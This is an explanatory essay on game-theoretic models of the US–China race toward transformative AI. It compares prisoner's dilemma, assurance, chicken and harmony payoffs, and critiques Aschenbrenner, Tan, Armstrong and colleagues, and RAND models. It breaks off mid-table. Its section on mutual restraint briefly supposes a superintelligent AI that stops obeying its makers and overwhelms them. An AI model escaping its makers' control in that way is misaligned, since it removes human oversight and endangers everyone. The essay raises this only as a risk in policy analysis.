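# How the AI cooperation game may change as capabilities approach transformative levels

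## The games and what turns one into another

States and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can race, developing it as fast as possible and accepting more risk to stay ahead or catch up, or they can practise restraint by pausing or going more slowly than they could. How well either choice turns out depends on what the rival chooses, which makes the situation a game in the technical sense. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions.

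The results also depend on how capable AI has become. Transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change economic and military power on the scale of an industrial revolution, would offer its makers far larger gains than a weak system and could do far more damage. The potential gains and dangers may not grow at the same rate, so rivals may face a different game later than they do today. Researchers disagree about which game that will be. Some expect the growing gains to make the race harder to stop. Others expect the growing danger to make mutual restraint possible, and still others expect rivals to turn to threats and sabotage. Sceptics doubt that any decisive moment will come.

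By December 2026, the leading AI systems are good enough at programming, mathematics, research and long tasks to make recursive self-improvement plausible, according to Conitzer (2026) in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better AI system, which builds a better one in turn. Companies have started to pursue it. A series of hacking incidents has also put the danger to computer security beyond serious dispute. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work), with more than $53 billion of investment.

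### Four payoffs, four games

Take two players, say the United States and China, and let each choose once between racing and restraint. Each player has four possible payoffs, and game theorists label them with letters that stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff:

- T: it races while the rival restrains
- R: both restrain
- P: both race
- S: it restrains while the rival races

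The order of these payoffs, from best to worst, determines which game the two players are in. An equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply if the rival restrains | Best reply if the rival races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Assurance game | R, T, P, S | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
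| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Race | Restrain | One races and the other restrains |
| Harmony | R above T, and S above P | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |

People who call AI an arms race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get P when they could have had R. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies this payoff order as central to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), and rejects that case. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, also starts its model of the US–China contest from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

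The assurance game, also called the trust dilemma or stag hunt, differs from the dilemma only in that each side's top two outcomes are swapped. Each side now prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone, and races only if it fears the other will. The name "stag hunt" comes from an example in Rousseau. Hunters who all keep their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes. A hunter who expects a neighbour to do this does better to chase a rabbit himself.

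Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is worse for both than the shame of swerving. Translated to AI, a mutual race is the worst outcome there is, and a player that is certain its rival will race does best to hold back. In harmony there is nothing to negotiate, because each side restrains for its own sake. (Usage varies here. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, applies the word to players who prefer S to T; Roussel and colleagues, like most people who model AI races, apply it where restraint is best whatever the rival does.)

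Scholars of international relations used these models long before anyone applied them to AI. Roussel and colleagues cite Glenn Snyder's 1971 article *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics* as one forerunner. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) compared the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma and argued that cooperation becomes more likely in either game when R or S rises, or when T or P falls. He also noticed that a large enough change in a payoff turns one game into another. Once war becomes so destructive that both sides rank a complete breakdown of cooperation last, they are playing chicken, and each will try to convince the other that it won't back down.

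Starting from the prisoner's dilemma, two changes in the payoff order matter. One is Jervis's shift to chicken, which happens when S exceeds P, so that a player would rather let a lone racer win than join the race. The other happens when R exceeds T, so that a player no longer wants to race even against a rival that is holding back. Grace (2026) has something like this in mind in *AI as a Trojan horse race* when she doubts that AI is an arms race at all, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

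If only R overtakes T, the dilemma becomes an assurance game. If only S overtakes P, it becomes chicken. If both happen, it becomes harmony. Bruns (2010), in *Transmuting Social Dilemmas into Win-win Games*, describes a map of two-player games linked by such swaps between payoffs next to each other in the ranking.

### Adding a shared catastrophe

A worked example shows how danger produces the crossings. It starts from a dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and adds the risk that racing causes a disaster. If it does, each player loses L, whoever caused it. The probability of disaster is 0 if neither player races, 0.05 if one does and 0.20 if both do.

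The expected loss is the probability of disaster times L. T and S both fall by 0.05 × L, because a lone racer endangers both players equally. P falls by 0.20 × L, and R stays at 3.

| Risk from a lone racer | L | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 3.75 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.05 | 10 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | Chicken |
| 0.05 | 25 | 2.75 | 3 | −3 | −0.25 | Harmony |
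| 0.15 | 10 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | Assurance game |
| 0.15 | 25 | 0.25 | 3 | −3 | −2.75 | Harmony |

In the top three rows, a player that joins a race already under way gains 1 point (P minus S) and adds 0.15 to the risk. Joining stops being worthwhile once 0.15 × L exceeds 1, which happens at an L of about 6.7. A player that starts a race against a restrained rival also gains 1 point but adds only 0.05 to the risk, so starting one remains worthwhile until L reaches 20. When L is between about 6.7 and 20, the game is chicken.

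If a lone racer's risk is 0.15 instead, and the risk when both race is still 0.20, the two thresholds swap. Starting a race now adds most of the risk, so it stops being worthwhile once the catastrophe's severity reaches 6.7. Joining one adds only 0.05, so it stays worthwhile until severity reaches 20. Between those thresholds the players are now in an assurance game, even though the catastrophe is no worse than before and a mutual race is no more likely to cause it.

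How the dilemma changes as danger grows depends on how much risk a lone racer creates compared with two. With these payoffs, the dilemma first becomes chicken if a lone racer creates less than half the risk of two, and an assurance game if it creates more than half. At exactly half, the game crosses both thresholds at once and turns directly into harmony.

Conitzer reaches two of these results with an even simpler model. Each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1 but does expected damage r to both players. If the risks add up, each player suffers expected damage 2r when both start. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4, and at r = 3/2 restraint is best whatever the rival does.

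He then tries the opposite assumption, that the risks don't add up. Perhaps self-improving AI always ends humanity or never does, and nobody yet knows which. In that case a second process adds no danger. At r = 3/2 this version gives a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants of a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Either would refuse to light candles if living there alone, but if the neighbour is lighting them anyway, lighting more doesn't raise the risk, so one may as well enjoy them. He finds it strange that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles. His best explanation is habit, because the tenants always used to light tiny candles and the shop now has only enormous ones.

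Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between his two assumptions. That would put a lone racer's risk at more than half of the pair's, which is the assurance route. But neither assumption allows for racers who become more careless because they have a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage, and a lone racer has less reason to do that. If competition makes each side careless enough, two racers are more than twice as dangerous as one, and chicken comes first. How much of the danger comes from the technology rather than the rivalry is an empirical question that is hard to settle in advance.

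In the assurance game at L = 10, a player does better to restrain if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Inspections and credible promises can provide that confidence, and once both sides have it, neither wants to cheat. In chicken at the same L, confidence that the rival will restrain is a reason to race. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each side races with probability one half, so a mutual race, the worst outcome for both, happens a quarter of the time.

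### What a larger prize does

The prize is what a player gains by reaching advanced AI first rather than second. A larger prize raises T, which works against the changes in the previous example. If T rises from 4 to 6 before losses are subtracted, the assurance game at L = 10 goes back to being a prisoner's dilemma (T, R, P and S are 4.5, 3, 0 and −0.5), and the harmony game at L = 25 with the safer lone racer goes back to being chicken (4.75, 3, −3 and −0.25). In the second case, R now overtakes T only when L passes 60, instead of 20. If coming second also gets worse, S drops, and it takes more danger for S to overtake P.

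A large enough prize can even end the dilemma by making the players prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Suppose two racers each have a one-in-two chance of winning. Adding 4 to the prize then adds 2 to P, which rises from 2 to 4 and passes R. Oye calls this situation deadlock, and he advises anyone who observes a conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why cooperation failed.

Some models of AI competition begin in deadlock. Conitzer's game is a deadlock when he sets r at 1/4, because both players then gain more from the technology than they lose to the risk. Another deadlock is the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where the payoffs for a single round are 2.4 for T, 2 for P, 1 for R and 0.6 for S. Unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end, and two safe players do better than two unsafe ones only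 when the maximum of that risk exceeds about 0.13. A small risk can therefore turn a deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma, where both players would gain if both cooperated but neither has a reason to go first.

Roussel and colleagues put prize and danger into the same formulas. In their model a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence. A racer that wins keeps control with probability s, which they set at 0.85; a pausing player that wins always keeps control. Let q be the chance that the rival wins when both go at the same pace, and let B stand for the speed advantage of racing, (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures technological uncertainty. A state then pauses alongside a pausing rival once

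C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival once

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

These two thresholds are again the points where R overtakes T and where S overtakes P. A bigger winner's advantage (W) raises both. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ at 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2. If W is 0.7, they fall to about 0.2 and 1.2. Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. That fits the one-half rule, because in this model one state racing alone carries about two thirds of the risk of both racing.

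Less uncertainty makes racing more attractive, because the speed gained by racing then determines the winner more reliably. With σ at 0.1 and W back at 1, the thresholds jump to about 1.6 and 8.9.

The formulas also show that two rivals can be in different games. With W at 1 and σ at 0.2, a state whose lead would win it 80% of races run at equal pace will pause once C passes about 0.3, even if its rival is racing, because it has little to gain from extra speed. The state behind keeps racing until C reaches about 1.8, even if the leader has paused. Roussel and colleagues call the region between these two values "Subversion". In this region, the leader's restraint is not enough to stop the laggard from racing, though their model is played only once and gives the leader no chance to resume racing when it sees the laggard closing in.

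### Payoffs as the players see them

These numbers describe what outcomes are worth, but governments act on what they think outcomes are worth. Jervis argued that leaders respond to the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their real situation. Between the world wars, for example, Britain and France both faced Germany, but France felt more threatened and kept a larger army, while the British hoped to win Germany over by conciliation. Jervis also describes a similar split within one country, over an American crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The two sides disagreed about S. Opponents of the programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

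The same thing can happen with T. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, ranks T, R, P and S as 4, 3, 2 and 1. It argues that AI will stay a prisoner's dilemma because nothing depletes the reward for reaching AGI first, whereas overfishing eventually empties the sea and so shrinks the reward for cheating. The post concedes that the reward may be an illusion, since a racer that loses control of its system wins nothing. But it says that belief in the reward is enough to keep the race going, and that only evidence that persuades both sides will end it. This is a fair objection to the idea that the game will change by itself, because a danger that nobody perceives doesn't affect anyone's choice, however large L is.

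Mistakes about a rival's payoffs can do as much harm as mistakes about one's own. Plous (1985) used survey data from the US Senate and from stand-ins for Soviet political elites, and concluded that the nuclear arms race was less a prisoner's dilemma than a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side preferred mutual disarmament but believed that the other preferred to arm alone.

The same error can occur in the worked example. If a lone racer's risk is 0.15 and both players put the loss from a catastrophe at 10, they are in an assurance game. But if each thinks the other puts the loss at only 5, each believes the other's payoffs are 3.25, 3, 1 and 0.25. Those payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so each expects that the other will race. Each therefore races too, although both would prefer that neither raced and neither is wrong about the danger.

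Sometimes decision-makers fail to consider one of the possible outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building a line after weighing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

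## The case that a larger prize makes the race harder to stop

Some analysts expect the race to become harder to stop as AI improves, because the runner-up would have more to lose. A country whose AI is a year behind today loses some business and some military edge, but it can catch up. If AI can reach decisive capability, a level that would let its holder dominate all rivals, the runner-up could lose its independence for good. As AI approaches that level, these analysts argue, the harm from coming second grows without limit, until leaders fear the rival more than they fear the technology.

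People who hold this view acknowledge the danger. David Tan, a finance scholar, grants in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. But a government that holds back while its rival builds the product faces the same risk of disaster, and is certain to lose the race if disaster doesn't happen. Tan concludes that Washington and Beijing can both know the technology is unsafe and still race.

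### Aschenbrenner's forecast and its record

The best-known version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. He compared it to the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, and Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000. If AI does a century of military research in a decade, he reasoned, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. A lead of months might be enough if AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. He thought even nuclear weapons wouldn't protect the country that was behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and tiny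 drones could sabotage its missiles.

Aschenbrenner expected no treaty to hold at that point. He argued that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that if it falls a few months behind, it may never catch up. He contrasted an AI treaty with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. Under an AI agreement, he argued, the situation would be more like a world with no nuclear weapons, where a country could overwhelm all the others through a secret crash programme. He called this danger "breakout".

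He didn't want a close race either. With a two-month lead, he wrote, the United States would have no margin for safety, but with a two-year lead it could spend six months making its systems safe. He proposed that once the United States was clearly winning, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and a promise not to build superintelligence. This plan can't work for both sides, since only one can have the lead. It also has a commitment problem. The United States would later be strong enough to break the deal and would no longer need China's cooperation, so it couldn't credibly promise to keep its word.

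Unusually, Aschenbrenner put dates on his forecasts. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and superintelligence by 2030.

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up well. He expected AI to master a test of PhD-level science questions within a generation or two of models. The best score rose from about 60% when he wrote to 94% by May 2026, according to the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026). *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article that credits him with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget. He was too optimistic about revenue. He expected AI to bring in more than $100 billion a year for big technology companies by about 2026, but *How did Leo do* (Harris,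 2026), an evaluation done largely by the AI model Claude, put the best figure at $60 billion in March 2026. Aschenbrenner has since become more confident. In November 2026, after his investment fund lost 65% in a quarter, he told investors to expect superintelligence in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*).

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done much worse. By May 2026 the leading American companies had not merged into a national project, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The US government had loosened its export controls on AI chips, although he had expected it to tighten them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* treats this assessment as provisional because some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later.

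Commenters on Harris's evaluation disagreed about whether a race between the United States and China had appeared. One saw no evidence of it. Another thought Chinese companies were more competitive than in 2024, but found little sign of a state push towards AGI and noted that Beijing had discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia chips.

These missed political forecasts matter more to the argument about the prize than the accurate benchmark forecasts do. Aschenbrenner expected rising capability to make governments see the prize and race for it. Capability has risen about as fast as he predicted, but governments have not mobilised as he expected. They may not believe in the prize yet, or it may be smaller than he thinks.

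According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), his clearest wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade. The leading Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the frontier in 2026. Under his theory, such a small gap creates the most dangerous kind of race. But it also suggests that whoever reaches AGI first won't be alone in having it for long.

### The first formal model

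Mathematical versions of the argument are older. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − E to a losing team, where E is the enmity between the teams. A team that comes second to a successful rival therefore loses E, so E is the size of the prize. When E is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

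Suppose there are n teams, each with a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, and nobody knows anyone's capability. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth E times the safety level. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. These effects balance when

safety = μ/(E × n),

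or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and E = 1, safety is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. Halving E brings full safety. With five teams and E back at 1, safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

A larger prize therefore makes the race more dangerous, but a worse disaster makes it safer, because E is the loss from coming second divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured relative to winning. If a disaster goes from being as bad as coming second to twice as bad, E falls from 1 to 0.5 and both teams in the example become fully safe.

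### Why the catastrophe drops out of Tan's model

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion, that the size of the disaster makes no difference. He published his model in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026). It models preemption, or acting early so that a rival does not act first. Two players are developing AGI. The first to deploy it is the leader, and the other is the follower.

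Some of Tan's letters clash with T, R, P and S, so different ones stand in for them here:

- V: the value of AGI if it is safe
- a: the chance that it is safe
- f: the follower's share of V
- D: the catastrophe cost, which each player suffers if it is unsafe
- I: the leader's investment

The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − f) × a × V − (1 − a) × D − I

Follower: f × a × V − (1 − a) × D

The term (1 − a) × D is the expected loss from a disaster, and it is in both lines because the follower suffers as much as the leader. A player deciding whether to lead or follow subtracts one line from the other, and the term cancels. Leading is better whenever

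V > I/((1 − 2f) × a).

There is no D in this threshold. Whether the deployment is worth making is a separate matter, and there D counts in full. The leader's payoff is above zero only when

V > (I + (1 − a) × D)/((1 − f) × a).

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. He also finds that the threshold at which deployment would benefit the two players jointly is higher still, because the disaster hits both of them.

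Take an investment of 1, a chance of safe AI of 0.5 and a follower's share of 0:

| Catastrophe cost (D) | Players deploy above | Deployment pays the leader above | Deployment pays the pair above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 20 | 2 | 22 | 42 |

If AGI is worth 6 and D is 10, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower 5, so each player would rather lead.

Tan makes two slips in describing the suicide region, though he correctly concludes that it widens as D grows. His condition for the region's existence wrongly includes V. The correct condition is D > f × I/((1 − 2f) × (1 − a)), so when the follower gets nothing (f = 0), any positive catastrophe cost creates a suicide region. He also reverses the sign of the region's width by subtracting the upper threshold from the lower one.

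The region widens because, as the danger grows, more of the deployments that would have happened anyway are not worth the risk. Greater danger doesn't make players deploy sooner, since players in the table deploy above 2 whether D is 10 or 20.

Danger does speed up the race when players think they are safer than their rivals. If a player puts its own chance of safe AI at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, being first prevents a riskier deployment, which adds a benefit of D × (0.5 − 0.4) that Tan calls the "saviour premium". At D = 10 the premium is 1, which lowers the deployment threshold from 2 to 0, so the player would deploy even if AGI were worth almost nothing. Tan attributes this reasoning to the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified building advanced AI by the need to get ahead of less careful or less trustworthy developers. Both sides can believe they are the safer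 one, though at most one of them can be right.

Under the same formula, a player's threshold can also rise with the catastrophe cost, D. A laggard that has cut corners might admit that its system is less safe than the leader's. If it puts its own system's chance of being safe at 0.5 and the rival's at 0.6, its threshold rises to 4 at D = 10 and to 6 at D = 20. The catastrophe cost cancels exactly only when a player thinks both systems are equally safe.

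### The option that both wait

Tan's cancellation comes from comparing leading with following, so it assumes that somebody deploys. Tan says he treats the rival's acceleration as the default. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which both sides can choose restraint before the race begins.

Putting the missing outcome back changes the result. Let both players get 0 if both wait. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first, so P is halfway between T and S. The other numbers stay as they were:

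| V | D | T: deploy alone | R: both wait | P: both rush | S: rival deploys alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −5.5 | 0 | −5.25 | −5 | Harmony |
| 6 | 10 | −3 | 0 | −4 | −5 | Assurance game |
| 16 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 2 | −5 | Deadlock |
| 16 | 20 | −3 | 0 | −6.5 | −10 | Assurance game |

The suicide region is an assurance game because, as in Conitzer's duplex, a second risk-taker adds no danger. Tan found the game's bad equilibrium, but it also has a good one, in which both players wait.

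The harm from a catastrophe, D, also matters again. When AGI is worth 16, doubling D from 10 to 20 turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this. He assumes that a country that doesn't strike first survives, sets the value of waiting at 0, and finds that a more harmful war raises the threshold for a first strike. When the follower's share is 0, his nuclear formula is identical to his formula for when deploying AGI is worthwhile.

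Tan could reply that a good equilibrium is no use to players who don't trust each other, and this is where the case for the larger prize is strongest. Let G be the gap between leading and following, and H the expected loss from deploying alone. A player in the assurance game waits only if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is at least

G/(G + 2H).

At D = 10, the required confidence rises from 25% when AGI is worth 6 to 82% when it is worth 11. If AGI is worth more than 12, no level of confidence is enough.

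Coming second can also be worse than Tan's equations assume. They set the follower's payoff to zero when the leader's AGI is safe, although Tan writes of lost sovereignty. If that loss lowers the follower's payoff by 20, the required confidence at V = 6 rises from 25% to 67%, and it approaches 100% as the loss grows without limit. Fear of the rival can therefore prevent restraint even where both players would prefer it. Greater harm from a catastrophe, D, has the opposite effect. With AGI worth 11 and no added loss for the follower, raising D from 10 to 20 cuts the required confidence from 82% to 29%.

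Waiting may also be worth more than 0. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer with more research time, but he calculates his thresholds from payoffs at a single moment, which leaves out what the players could gain by waiting. If waiting raises the chance of safe AI from 0.5 to 0.75, a leader with V at 6 and D at 10 expects to gain 1 by deploying later, instead of losing 3 by deploying now.

As evidence for his model, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe. His model predicts this, but so does any model in which leaders don't believe the warnings.

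### Sharing the prize and watching the rival

Tan's main remedy is to guarantee the follower part of the prize. With D at 10, the suicide region disappears when the follower's share reaches about 45%. At that share, players deploy only once AGI is worth 22, which is also when deployment starts to benefit the pair as a whole. With D at 20, the share has to be about 48%, and at an even split neither player has any reason to be first.

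He suggests a treaty version of the "windfall clause", an earlier proposal for distributing the profits of AI. Such a treaty would be difficult to enforce because the leader in Tan's scenario dominates its rival completely. Its promise to hand over nearly half the gains therefore has the same commitment problem as Aschenbrenner's deal.

Tan's other remedy is liability. A regulator would make the leader post a bond and keep the money if the leader deployed an unsafe system. Tan calculates that a bond of twice the catastrophe cost would raise the deployment threshold to the best level for the pair, from 2 to 22 in the example. He says this eliminates the suicide region, but the bond also raises the leader's break-even point from 12 to 32, so between 22 and 32 the leader still deploys at an expected loss to itself.

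Tan's formula and text don't match here either. In the formula, the leader loses the bond only if the AI proves unsafe, while in the text it loses the bond whenever it deploys without a safety certificate. Under the text's rule, a bond of 10 would have the same effect as a bond of 20 under the formula's. Tan accepts that no company or state could post a bond twice the size of a global catastrophe, and considers liability most useful for disasters that people would survive.

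He expects verification, such as monitoring of computing hardware and independent safety audits, to calm the race early on. A leader that can see its rival is years from deploying can take the time to make its system safe. Near the end, the same information could speed the race up, because a laggard that sees the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can raise the chance of disaster. With two teams, μ = 1 and E = 1, that chance is one half if the teams know nothing about capabilities. It rises to two thirds whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's. Teams that find themselves in a close contest cut safety to win. But the teams in that model can only choose how careful to be, and cannot agree to stop.

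Tan makes his case for the calm and the sprint in words, because his equations have no term for monitoring. The version of the model with waiting supports both claims. While the players are in an assurance game, proof that the rival is waiting makes waiting the best reply. Once deploying is better than waiting even if the rival waits, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each player learns from the same proof that it can still deploy first. In the worked example, the game changes when the value of AGI exceeds the catastrophe cost by more than 2. If the catastrophe cost grows as fast as the prize, the sprint may never start.

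## The case that growing danger makes mutual restraint possible

Other analysts agree that superintelligence would be an enormous prize, but they argue that leaders will have more reason to hold back as it gets closer, because an AI powerful enough to defeat every army could also destroy the country that built it. Tan's catastrophe cost cancelled out because he assumed that somebody would deploy, whereas in these analysts' models both sides can hold back.

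### Turning the racers' assumptions against them

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that Aschenbrenner and others use to justify racing: that the first country to build superintelligence gains decisive capability, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Without defending either assumption, they argue that anyone who believes both should try to avoid a race.

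One reason is that a race could lead to war. A government that expects a rival's project to end its independence has a motive to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. The leading country would be safe from attack if its rival didn't know what was coming, but then the rival wouldn't be racing. It would also be safe if it could hide the project, which would be hard with something that needs so much electricity and so many buildings. The rival might decide not to attack because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat. A rival that could steal the research would have less need to attack, but then the leader would have no lead.

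The other main danger is loss of control. An AI that could overwhelm China's armed forces could also overwhelm America's if it stopped obeying its makers. If AI can give one country a decisive lead, such an accident is also more likely, according to Katzke and Futerman. A decisive lead would require very fast improvement, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. That speed would leave developers little time to work out how to control each new system.

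A country that survived both dangers could still lose its political freedoms. The few people who controlled its superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals, and could use that advantage to stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman think this undercuts the argument that the United States must race to protect democracy.

They conclude that the contest is an assurance game, in which a government that wants only to survive has no reason to take these risks if its rival isn't taking them. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 if both governments hold back (R), 2 for taking the risks while the rival holds back (T), 1 if both take them (P), and 0 for holding back while the rival takes them (S). (The table has to be read with the column player's payoff first. Read the usual way, it describes a harmony game.) With those payoffs, a government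 should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same, so even poor inspections could be good enough.

The 11% depends on made-up payoffs, though, and another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. There, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build its own, which would be as disastrous for the United States as losing control, whether or not China controls it. The United States therefore has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster if it builds and an 80% chance if it doesn't, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too.

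Danger does lower the required confidence. If the American project also had a 20% chance of provoking a ruinous war, the United States would have only a 72% chance of avoiding disaster by building, and 72% confidence would be enough. In this example the required confidence always equals the chance of surviving one's own project, so a government that needed only 11% confidence would have to believe that its project was 89% likely to end in ruin.

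The argument also works only on people who hold both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage has less reason to fear a preventive attack or a sudden leap beyond human control, and can still gain from being first. Some people in the race also want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

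### When danger outweighs the advantage of speed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) gives a formula for how much danger is enough to make mutual restraint possible. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both also lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

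Two countries going at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half. The payoffs are:

- T = (1 − x) × A + x × B − c
- R = (A + B)/2
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = x × A + (1 − x) × B − c

Accelerating against a slower rival therefore brings an expected gain of

g = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

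before the cost of the danger. If g is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in an assurance game.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so g is 2. At c = 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, so both countries race. At c = 3, they are 5, 6, 3 and 1, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual racing.

To hold back, each country needs to be at least g/c confident that the other will too, where g is the advantage of being first and c is the danger. With g at 2, that threshold is 67% when c is 3 and 20% when c is 10. But if g doubles along with c, the threshold doesn't change. Growing danger makes restraint easier in this model only if it grows proportionally faster than the advantage of being first.

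However large the danger c becomes, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it faces the full danger either way. Similarly, in Conitzer's duplex, one tenant's candles are enough to create the full danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. A country could then do best by holding back even if its rival was racing.

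They also built a version that runs over time. In each round AGI arrives with some probability, here called m, and until it does the countries earn interim gains from ordinary AI. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

m/(1 − m) × (g − c) < interim gain from mutual restraint − interim gain from racing alone.

With g still at 2 and c at 3, the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. But if a lone racer earns 0.1 more per round from ordinary AI than it would under mutual restraint, the formula permits restraint only when m is above about 9% per round. When AGI is further off, the countries race for everyday profits, even though they would be willing to hold back if it were close. This may be why companies that say they fear AGI still compete so hard over chatbots and coding tools.

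Abraham and colleagues list distant AGI among the conditions that make cooperation easier. That is true only if restraint also has the higher payoff in the meantime. For example, with c at 1 and an interim bonus of 0.1 for restraint, cooperation is possible while m is below 9% and stops being possible as AGI approaches. Shorter timelines can therefore help or hurt cooperation, depending on whether the final prize or the final danger is larger.

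Mutual restraint is easier to sustain when countries can react to each other. Suppose both hold back until one accelerates, after which both race for good. Ignoring interim gains, a country then benefits from accelerating first only if AGI arrives in the round before its rival responds, so restraint is stable when c is larger than m × g. With m at 10% and g at 2, c needs to be just over 0.2, compared with 2 in the one-shot game. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as m rises, and this result depends on the rival noticing the breach within one round.

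### From dilemma to assurance in four tables

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and revise them step by step. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| Payoffs after each step | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
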